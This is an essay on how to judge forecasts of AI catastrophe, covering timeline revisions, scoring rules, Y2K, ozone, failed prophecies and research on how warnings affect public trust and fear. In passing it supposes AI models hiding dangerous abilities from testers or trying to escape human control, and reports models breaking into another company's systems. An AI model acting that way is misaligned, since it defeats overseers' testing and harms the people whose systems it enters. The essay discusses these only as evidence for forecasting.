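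Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts but notes that it showed the authors' mode, the timeline they thought most likely. Their medians were slower, so the scenario's good score slightly overstates their accuracy. If their November view is right, the January medians that newspapers reported as a retreat from alarmism gave dates that were much too late.

Lifland is also an example of a sceptic who shortened his timeline. In 2021 his median for transformative AI was about 2060, partly because he suspected that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. In July 2022 he moved it to about 2050 and wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests, one of them in mathematics. He admitted which direction he had been wrong in, named the evidence and gave a new number, and people who announce a delay should do the same.

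### Excuses and revisions

Philip Tetlock began studying political experts in the 1980s, after noticing how fundamentally the most respected ones disagreed about the cold war, as Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes seven ways in which they defended forecasts that had failed:

| Defence | What the expert says |
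|---|---|
| Conditions not met | My forecast assumed something that didn't happen |
| Outside shock | Something nobody could foresee got in the way |
| Almost right | It very nearly happened |
| Wrong only about timing | It hasn't happened yet, but it will |
| Unpredictable world | Nobody can forecast this sort of thing |
| The right mistake | It was better to err in this direction |
| Unlikely event | I said it was improbable, not impossible |

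Any of these can be true, but Tetlock complained that experts used them selectively. They often explained that a failed forecast had almost been right, but seldom said that a successful one had almost been wrong.

Forecasters who miss a date naturally defend themselves by saying they were wrong only about timing. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He did admit a real error, but a student who gave up radiology in 2016 needed the timing to be right. Kokotajlo's decision to push back his forecast in January 2026 is easier to defend because he had published a median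 later than 2027 before the scenario came out. Sceptics who predict that progress is about to stall can also say they were wrong only about timing when it continues, and their prediction can't be proved wrong if they never give a date.

A forecaster can fairly defend a failed forecast by saying that its conditions weren't met, if they stated those conditions beforehand. The AI Futures Project can therefore use its assumption of full-speed development to defend its forecasts since August, but not its earlier ones. Similarly, a sceptic who said that language models would never do something may answer that the system that did it was more than a language model. This is convincing only if the original prediction would have led a reasonable listener to expect such a system to succeed.

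Lifland told the AXRP podcast that, despite the fixation on 2027, many people had learned that AGI could come quickly. He came close to excusing a forecasting error because it had good effects. Those effects may be a good reason to be glad that the scenario was popular, but they don't show whether the date was accurate. A sceptic who prefers false reassurance to panic could excuse a missed danger in the same way.

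In the November update, the authors looked for mistakes in the model after an event with a forecast probability below 4% occurred, rather than calling it bad luck. Such events do sometimes happen, so a single one doesn't prove that a model is wrong. But a wrong model will produce such surprises more often, so it makes sense to check.

### What makes a revision useful

A forecaster needs to record the reasons for each revision when making it. Lifland's history of his own forecasts goes back to 2018, but he can't fully remember the reasons for two of the largest changes since 2022. He thinks one of them, from 2038 to 2035, was at least partly due to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. A dated note would have shown how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from the people around him, which readers need to know to judge how independent the forecast is.

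The record should include predictions that somebody can score. *Hurtling through 2026* chose five subjects, such as video and mathematics, and in each gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. If these estimates are well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Ten predictions are too few to measure calibration well, but enough to expose a serious bias. AI at first seemed to have clearly accomplished one of the mathematical tasks, but the result looked more ambiguous on inspection, which is a good reason to agree beforehand on who will judge.

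It also helps if other people answer the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of this kind. Its respondents expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025 on the programming test that AI 2027 had misjudged, but the actual score was 81%. So the scenario's mistake on that test was common, and not limited to people who expected superintelligence in 2027.

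A correction should appear where people saw the original claim. The note on AI 2027's front page is in the right place, but it came more than seven months after publication. A blog post about newspaper errors will reach few of the newspapers' readers, so the newspapers should have printed corrections themselves. Someone who calls a forecast "pure fantasy" on social media and turns out to be wrong should admit it there.

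A revision should compare the same statistic for the same milestone and mention any change in the forecast's conditions. A newspaper could have reported the January 2026 change accurately in two sentences: "Kokotajlo's median date for AGI has moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, because progress has been slower than he expected. His most likely year has moved from 2027 to 2028 or 2029, and he still sees about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027."

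## When has a forecast of catastrophe been proved wrong?

A forecast of catastrophe is easiest to prove wrong when the forecaster names a date and claims to be certain. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, announced that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May 2011, and billboards across the United States carried the words "the Bible guarantees it". When nothing visible happened, he explained that the judgment had been spiritual and that the physical world would end on 21 October. It did not, and he apologised the next year.

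In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich gave scientific reasons for his forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He also wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere, but the world's death rate fell, partly because of new varieties of wheat and rice. Ehrlich could not fairly claim that these crops had averted the disaster he forecast, because he had said that no crash program would prevent it. In 2009 he and his wife Anne wrote that perhaps the book's most serious flaw was that it was too optimistic about the future.

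Few people who warn about AI make claims that could be proved wrong this plainly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does make such a claim, which would be false if somebody built superintelligence with roughly current methods and people survived. But the claim has no date, so it can't be proved wrong until somebody builds superintelligence that way. Most other warnings are probabilities. A single outcome can count against a probability forecast but can't refute it, unless the forecast was 0% or 100%.

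### Scoring a single forecast

The usual way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1.

| Forecast of catastrophe by a given date | Score if the date passes safely | Score if the catastrophe happens |
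|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.1% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Over many forecasts, people get the best average score (lower is better) by giving the probability they believe. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 10% averages 0.09, one who says 0% averages 0.10, and one who says 50% averages 0.25. The first two scores are so close that it takes a long record to tell those forecasters apart.

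When the forecast date passes without a catastrophe, that also changes how much to trust one forecaster relative to another. The person who said 95% gave a 5% chance of no catastrophe, and the person who said 10% gave a 90% chance. The outcome therefore favours the second forecaster by 90 to 5, or 18 to 1. A listener who had trusted them equally should now be about 95% confident in the second.

If the forecast date passes without a catastrophe, that barely separates someone who said 10% from a sceptic who said 0.1%. The first gave safety a 90% chance and the sceptic gave it 99.9%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by only 1.11 to 1. If people are still alive in September 2036, the outcome will be almost as compatible with Evan Hubinger's forecast of an extinction risk above 10% as with his critics' forecasts, though critics will probably announce that he was wrong. His forecast is also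 hard to score because it gives only a lower limit. A forecast of 10% would have a squared error of 0.01 and one of 40% would have 0.16, and nobody can tell which to use.

### How much do quiet years show?

Suppose one forecaster thinks AI carries a steady 10% risk of extinction per decade and another thinks the risk is 1%. The first would put the chance of five safe years at √0.90, or about 95%, and the second at √0.99, or about 99.5%. Five safe years would favour the lower forecast by about 1.05 to 1. At this rate, it would take about 300 safe years to reach the 18 to 1 that a single date provided against the forecast of 95%.

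Even this overstates what the years since ChatGPT's release can show, because hardly anyone thinks the risk is the same every year. Most people who warn of extinction expect nearly all the danger to come from systems that do not exist yet, so both they and the sceptics predicted safe years until those systems arrive. Paul Christiano's forecast from September 2026 is a better test, since it put a 15% chance on a loss of control within three years. If people still control AI in September 2029, the evidence will favour a forecaster who said zero over Christiano by about 1.18 to 1.

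If the catastrophe happens, a sceptic who gave it a 0.1% chance will deserve a score of almost 1, the worst possible. But after an extinction nobody will be left to calculate the score, so whenever people can score forecasts of extinction, the sceptics will have the better scores. People might survive a permanent loss of human control, however, and learn who had been right.

Most of the testing therefore has to come from predictions about what AI systems can do and how they behave. For example, a warner might give a 60% chance that the next generation of models will hide dangerous abilities from its testers, while a sceptic gives 10%. If the models do hide them, the evidence favours the warner by 6 to 1, which is stronger than the evidence that 180 years without a catastrophe would give for the lower of the two steady forecasts. If they don't, the evidence favours the sceptic by 90 to 40,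 or 2.25 to 1.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project showed that good questions of this kind are hard to find. If deceptive behaviour in a test raises someone's estimate of the risk, honest behaviour in the same test must lower it, at least a little. If Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are right that safe tests reveal little about a system that could kill everyone, the misbehaviour of today's models supports their case less than it seems to.

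### Did the Year 2000 repairs prevent a disaster?

A safe outcome is harder to interpret when people acted on the warning. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s experts warned that vast numbers of systems might fail at once, and some people expected blackouts, lost bank balances and the end of civilisation. Companies and governments spent $300–500 billion on repairs, including about $100 billion in the United States, and very little went wrong when the date changed.

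In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged that the American spending had been necessary. The best evidence that the faults were real comes from engineers who set clocks forward as a test. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a 1998 test at a Swedish nuclear plant in which the computers failed to recognise the new date and shut down the reactor. In a similar test at a Chrysler factory, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Some faults escaped repair. A program in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate women's dates of birth in January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

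These cases show that two-digit dates could do harm, but not that they would have caused a collapse. A reactor that shuts itself down has failed safely. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money was wasted, and that it would have been enough to protect a few critical systems and repair the others when they failed. His main evidence is that places that did little to prepare also had little trouble. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, Eastern Europe mostly ignored it, and many small American businesses made no preparations. The year 1999 was also an early test, because the consultancy Gartner expected 35% of the failures to occur then, as accounting systems began to handle dates in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system that year, so there was little reason to expect many in 2000.

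Defenders of the repairs answer that the unprepared benefited from other people's work. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* notes that software companies distributed corrections worldwide. According to Thomas, automated tools cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents, which let late starters catch up. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem adds that many organisations abroad turned their clocks back or switched to manual operation. It also found that news services had reported faults in many of the 32 countries that officially had none.

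Quiggin replies that if waiting worked so well for Italy, Australia should have waited too. That is a good argument for any one country but not for all of them, since somebody had to develop the tools. Italy is also a weaker example than it seems, because it spent $97 per telephone line in 1999, about half the American level, according to figures that Thomas quotes.

The worst fears had lost much of their basis before the date arrived. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2–3% of the chips built into machinery would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, the projection based on test results was 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Thomas accepts that some people exaggerated, partly because companies had something to sell and partly as "a necessary step" to get people to act. Exaggerating to get people to act resembles the excuse that it was better to err in this direction, and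 it does not make the original claims more accurate.

All three accounts support what their authors had done or said beforehand. Thomas had led the Year 2000 work at the consultancy Deloitte, the committee had spent two years urging companies to prepare, and Quiggin had doubted the danger in newspaper columns since 1998. An independent study might have settled more of the dispute, but Quiggin found that neither the Australian nor the American government had compared the costs with the benefits. Australia's official report on a programme that cost an estimated A$12 billion was 17 pages long. On the available evidence, the repairs prevented many real faults, a few of them dangerous, but nobody has shown that they prevented a catastrophe, and much of the work could probably have waited.

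### How can people tell a prevented disaster from a false alarm?

The ozone layer is a much clearer case of prevention. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of CFCs.

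Quiggin's comparison between countries is impossible here because there was no second Earth on which people kept using CFCs. But chemists could reproduce the reactions in a laboratory, and research aircraft found the predicted chlorine compounds where ozone was vanishing. Serious damage appeared before the remedy, and the ozone layer slowly started to recover after the gases began to decline. A team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world without the treaty and estimated in 2009 that it would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. That figure comes from a model, but scientists had checked its chemistry against what actually happened.

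Suppose governments sign a treaty on superintelligence in 2027 and nothing terrible has happened by 2040. People who warned of catastrophe will say the treaty worked, and sceptics will say there was never any danger. The lack of a catastrophe would not by itself support either side. Those who gave the warnings would have a good case if researchers could show in secure tests that systems built without the treaty's safeguards still tried to escape human control, and that the safeguards stopped them. If equally capable systems without safeguards repeatedly behaved well, the sceptics would have a good case.

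People who warn of catastrophe can make it easier to tell whether they were wrong by saying beforehand which measures would be enough to prevent it and what should change if those measures work. Otherwise they can credit any safe year to whatever precautions people took. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they cite the Year 2000 problem as a false alarm without mentioning the software repairs made beforehand.

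### What believers do when prophecy fails

The best-known study of a failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group undercover. By their account, its members had avoided publicity before that date. When no saucer came, Martin said she had received a message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The members then became more convinced, by the same account, and began seeking converts. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that people are uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts,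 and try to reduce the conflict.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, argues from Festinger's newly unsealed papers that the book's main claims were false and that its authors knew it. (This Kelly is an independent scholar, not the philosopher who wrote about disagreement.) The group had been seeking converts for months. According to the book, more than fifty editors and publishers received an announcement of the flood and apparently none printed it, but a flying-saucer magazine did in September 1954. The group broke up soon after the predicted date passed. Martin told another magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings never defend the prophecy.

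The researchers had also interfered. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night itself he openly doubted her first explanation, then came back into the house and declared that his faith had returned. Martin wrote the message saying the flood had been called off only after that. The observers also helped keep the group believing, because members took the unexplained arrival of these strangers as a sign.

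Kelly's evidence is strong on the recruiting and the interference but a little weaker on what people believed afterwards. In her statement to the magazine, Martin denied ever having expected a rescue, rather than admitting a mistake. Her later silence could have come from embarrassment as easily as from lost belief, and she and her two closest followers went on believing in messages from space. But other studies support Kelly's general point. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses after failed predictions did not find the surge of recruiting that Festinger's team described, and in several cases recruiting or conviction declined.

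Scholars of religion have often concluded that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study. He reports that of five groups listed as survivors in one influential review, two had disintegrated immediately and a third had lost many members. A commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* noted that, if Kelly is right, the psychologists reacted to a failed prediction just as their theory says believers do, by reinterpreting the evidence and seeking converts.

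So Festinger's book is poor evidence that people who warn about AI will cling to their forecasts after the predicted date passes. Some may, as some sceptics have after their own predictions failed. But how people on either side react to a failed forecast shows how open they are to evidence, and has little bearing on how dangerous AI is.

### Do past failures make warnings about AI false?

In a public debate in 2023, Yann LeCun answered warnings about AI with a list of earlier scares. *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* quotes his examples, including Socrates' fear that writing would ruin people's memories and the belief that train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. The essay objects that everything on the list turned out to be safe. Such lists leave out the warnings that proved right, such as warnings that airships were too dangerous for passengers, doctors' warnings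 about tobacco, and scientists' warnings about lead in petrol.

A fairer test would collect warnings as people make them and count how many come true. The closest example may be a 2013 review by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner for the European Environment Agency. They examined 88 warnings about health and the environment that critics had called false alarms, and found only four that clearly were. Some of the other 84 were still unresolved, so they can't all be counted as correct, but the review suggests that people are too quick to remember a warning as foolish.

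A commenter on the essay offers a better version of LeCun's argument. Early engines often caught fire, and engineers made them safe by learning from each failure. If AI can also fail in small ways first, people will probably learn to control it. This shifts the dispute from past scares to whether AI allows second chances, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

The record of extinction forecasts is biased. *Memetic Judo #1* points out that such a forecast can come true only once, and nobody would be left to record it. Even so, a long period of survival is some evidence of low risk. Similarly, a crew that crosses a bay without hitting a mine has some reason to think there are few mines, even though a crew that hit one could not report it. Some philosophers disagree, because only survivors can ever look at the record. The bias also does not apply to Ehrlich's famine forecast, because a famine that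 killed hundreds of millions would have left billions of people to record it.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes the related argument that forecasts become much less accurate with distance and that the base rate of human extinction is zero. Our species has lasted about 300,000 years, which is good evidence that volcanoes and asteroids rarely threaten to wipe it out. It is not the same kind of evidence about superintelligence, which did not exist during that time. The inaccuracy of long-range forecasts is as much a reason to distrust confident reassurance as confident warnings.

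People who warn about AI should study Ehrlich more closely than the other failed prophets. Camping and Martin relied on revelation, but Ehrlich was a scientist who reasoned from real trends. He wrongly assumed that farming would not improve fast enough. People who warn about AI could make a similar mistake if they assume that safety research and governments will stay as weak as they are now. Sceptics who expected language models to stop improving have already underestimated how quickly a technology could advance, as Ehrlich did.

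## What do grim forecasts do to the people who hear them?

Many speakers decide what to say about AI catastrophe partly by predicting how listeners will react. Some leave out their doubts because they expect that admitting them would lose listeners' trust. Others avoid the subject of extinction because they think it terrifies people, sounds too remote to move them, or distracts from the harm AI does now. Researchers have tested several of these beliefs, though seldom with forecasts about AI.

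### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement.

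Across the four online experiments combined, the verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and the range lowered it by 0.15. A randomly chosen person who saw the bare figure would trust the number more than a randomly chosen person who read the verbal statement about 65% of the time, and more than one who saw the range about 54% of the time. With no effect, both percentages would be 50%. The verbal statement lowered trust in the people behind the number by 0.21 standard deviations, and the range hardly lowered it at all.

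The fifth experiment used a live BBC News article about unemployment, with 1,531 readers. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the official rate of 3.9% noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. The word "estimated" had almost no effect, and in one of the online experiments people who read it thought the number was no less certain than one given alone. So a journalist who writes "an estimated 10% chance of extinction" probably does not convey any uncertainty.

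All these numbers were statisticians' measurements of the present, whereas a forecast of extinction isn't based on any measurement. Some of the ranges were wide. One article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, and even that did not significantly reduce trust. But expert estimates of the probability of extinction can differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and nobody knows how audiences respond to a range that wide.

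Later work is mostly consistent with this. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, showed Covid-19 statistics to 10,519 people and found that giving a range might slightly lower trust in the number but not in its source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. But most of those studies used invented communicators, who had no reputation to lose, unlike an AI researcher who has warned the public for years.

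Admitting uncertainty early may help preserve trust when the evidence changes. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes an experiment in which people read a government representative's statement about a Covid-19 vaccine and then learned that the vaccine worked less well than expected. Trust generally fell, but less among people whose first message had admitted uncertainty. Forecasters who expect to revise their dates, as the AI 2027 team has done repeatedly, therefore have a practical reason to publish their doubts from the start.

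### When people learn that experts disagree

Disagreement seems to bother audiences more than error margins do. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 68 experiments, with 38,947 participants in all, by the kind of uncertainty people had read about. Ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. Disagreement among experts accounted for most of the negative effects, and Gustafson and Rice write that it never had a positive one. (Their own table seems to include an exception, a study of electromagnetic fields.)

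The contrast looks weaker in a newer analysis of 43 articles. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that disagreement shifted attitudes against the message by 0.12 standard deviations and numerical uncertainty by 0.15. Both effects are small, and neither kind of uncertainty changed how credible people found the message.

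A "negative" effect in this research usually means that people believed the message less or were less willing to act on it. That is bad for someone who wants to persuade them, but it may be good reasoning, because people should become less sure of a claim when they learn that many experts reject it.

In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) told 1,000 Americans about different levels of scientific agreement and found that even a small sceptical minority reduced support for dealing with an environmental problem. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate, so people apparently assume that scientists agree unless they learn otherwise. According to Gustafson and Rice, the effect also depended on trust. Stronger agreement raised support only among people who already trusted scientists,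 and lowered it among those who did not, possibly because it looked like collusion.

If people make the same assumption about AI, someone who hears only Evan Hubinger or only Yann LeCun will mistake that one view for the profession's. Both sides would then gain from leaving out the disagreement. But experts disagree far more about AI than climate scientists do about warming, and since September 2026 many people have heard both views. Mentioning dissent again may therefore have less effect than mentioning it did in the environmental experiment.

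### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics such as Natasha Lennard argue that talk of apocalypse distracts from problems that AI already causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants saw five headlines about existential risk, five about immediate harms or five about benefits, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

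Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggested that the headlines had distracted them from those harms. The effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with 4,800 people in the third study.

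This is good evidence about how one set of headlines affects an individual reader's opinions. It is much weaker evidence about the effect on newspapers, research funders and parliaments, which have limited space, money and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and treats the effect on institutions as an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes further and concludes that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. But attention to present harms could have grown even if the warnings slowed that growth. Ruling that out would require knowing how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings.

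### Do they persuade or mobilise?

A longer, more personal message can shift opinion more than a few headlines can. At a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares gave a short talk, answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions, in about an hour. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed a questionnaire both before and after. These respondents' average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

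The people who knew least about the subject were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The share of all 89 who felt very or completely confident in their answers rose from 17% to 28%, and newcomers gained the most confidence. An hour is a weak basis for becoming more certain about a question specialists have disagreed on for years. But the survey had no control group, and the audience had just listened to one of the two people running it, so some may have given the answers they thought he wanted.

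People can believe a warning without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction is a poor subject for a campaign. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and those about extinction performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children performed best. They suggest that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The first explanation rests on terror management theory, but when many laboratories jointly repeated one of that theory's classic experiments, they did not find the original effect.

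Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they know the practical problem well but also have a professional interest in the answer. Part of their evidence was that three years of prominent warnings had produced little public interest in regulation. That evidence looks weaker since September 2026, when, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, senators and representatives of both parties called for action within two days of Jacob Coxon's thread. Unlike a test message, though, the thread came from an insider, two months after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. Politicians may also respond to such things faster than voters do.

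A message can also mobilise people while misleading them. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children, partly to create demand for measures that would also reduce AI's larger risks. A campaigner who sincerely worries about jobs can do this honestly, but one who cares mainly about extinction and keeps quiet about it because the subject tests badly is doing what Coxon accused the industry's leaders of doing.

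### How many people believe it?

Before Coxon resigned, most Americans were already telling pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, in which 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity and 63% thought it was at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for humans to control. The public seems much gloomier than AI researchers, whose median estimate in 2023 was 5%, although some people may call a 10% chance "somewhat likely".

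Public First ran a poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, days after the thread. Express News' *63 فیصد امریکی سمجھتے ہیں کہ اے آئی انسانیت کے ختم کرسکتی* (2026), in Urdu, gives the sample as 2,064 American adults. A Chinese-language report from Russia's state news agency, Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), has a fuller breakdown:

| Risk that AI destroys humanity | Share of respondents |
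|---|---|
| Almost certain to happen | 17% |
| Large or moderate risk | 46% |
| Small risk | 15% |
| No risk | 7% |
| No answer | 15% |

Some newspaper summaries of these answers overstated the public's alarm, and others understated it. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) seems to have added the first two rows together, but people who call a risk moderate have not said they fear it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds warned of "moderate risk", which hides the 17% who were almost certain.

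The poll can't show how much the September warnings changed opinion. Its 63% and the 53% from 2025 come from different questions, so the difference between them is not a trend. YouGov has asked comparable questions over time. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups have lived through the same advances in AI and had access to much the same warnings, so politics, or trust in the people giving the warnings, must explain part of the change.

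People also rank other dangers higher. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but the pollsters wrote that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause in developing more advanced systems and 31% opposed it. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, so support for a pause may depend on which other options the pollster offers.

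It is easy to agree with a pollster, and people may give the answer without thinking about it again. In the Yahoo survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People can expect a technology to destroy them and still use it, which SmarterArticles finds strange, because giving up a chatbot would not make anyone safer. People who take climate change seriously still drive. The polls do not show whether the belief distresses the people who hold it.

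### Do false alarms teach people to ignore warnings?

Tornado warnings offer the best evidence on how grim forecasts affect people, because forecasters have issued many thousands of them and can check each one. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examines tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, after allowing for differences such as the strength of the storm. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio went with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

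Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe how people responded to sirens, so they could only infer that people ignored them. Surveys give this inference mixed support. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the American south-east. Respondents overestimated how accurate warnings are, and their impressions were unrelated to their county's record. A county's false-alarm ratio also did not predict whether people said they took shelter. However, people may overstate how careful they are, and deaths are harder to misreport.

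In a laboratory study by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided whether to treat roads against ice after reading a forecast. Frequent false alarms made them somewhat less likely to follow advice, but modest reductions in false alarms made little difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice helped more, leading participants to follow it more often and make better decisions. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their local warning system often missed tornadoes trusted the weather service less, as did people who thought it gave too many false alarms.

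Some of this probably carries over to AI. A warning that comes true one time in four is in effect a 25% forecast, and people seem to tolerate that, especially if somebody tells them the odds. But they learn within an hour whether a tornado came, and sheltering takes only a few minutes. Nobody will know for years whether a warning of extinction was justified, and acting on it might mean halting an industry. The closest equivalent to a tornado false alarm is a failed prediction that AI will reach some level of ability, such as superhuman AI, by a particular year. Repeated failures could lead people to discount warnings of extinction, just as repeated mistaken claims that AI had stopped improving could lead them to discount the sceptics.

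### Reports of distress

Journalists began to report on frightened people within weeks of Coxon's resignation. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder "stopped dead in her tracks" when she read the warnings on her phone, just after taking her children to elementary school. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) collects accounts from therapists. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, told the New York Times that she now regularly discussed fears about AI with clients, including those outside the technology industry.

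These accounts are good evidence that the fear exists, and Kinder's identifies what set it off. They can't show how common the fear is, because therapists see people who have sought help, and those in Silicon Valley see many who work near AI. Their descriptions also mix several fears. The therapist Mark Wilkes, whom Coleman quotes, coined "techistential dread" for a feeling that covers lost opportunities as well as threats to "human thriving". Coleman predicts that the number of such clients will probably "rise exponentially" but gives no count of how many there are now.

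Standard measures of AI anxiety provide little information about fear of catastrophe. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) gave school students 11 questions from a widely used scale, on learning about AI and on AI replacing human work. Their strongest fear was that AI would make people lazier. The full scale also covers AI getting out of control, but in the sense of a product malfunctioning. Polls about AI catastrophe measure concern or belief. No published survey seems to measure how much fear of AI catastrophe, as distinct from fear for one's job, disrupts people's lives.

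In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about it, 56% agreed that humanity was doomed, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change affected their daily lives, for instance by disturbing their sleep or concentration. There is no figure like the last one for AI. Respondents were answering questions about climate in particular, and nobody assessed them clinically. The survey also can't separate the effects of forecasts from those of direct experience. Young people in the Philippines and India reported more disruption than those in the United States or Britain, and they also live with more severe storms and heat.

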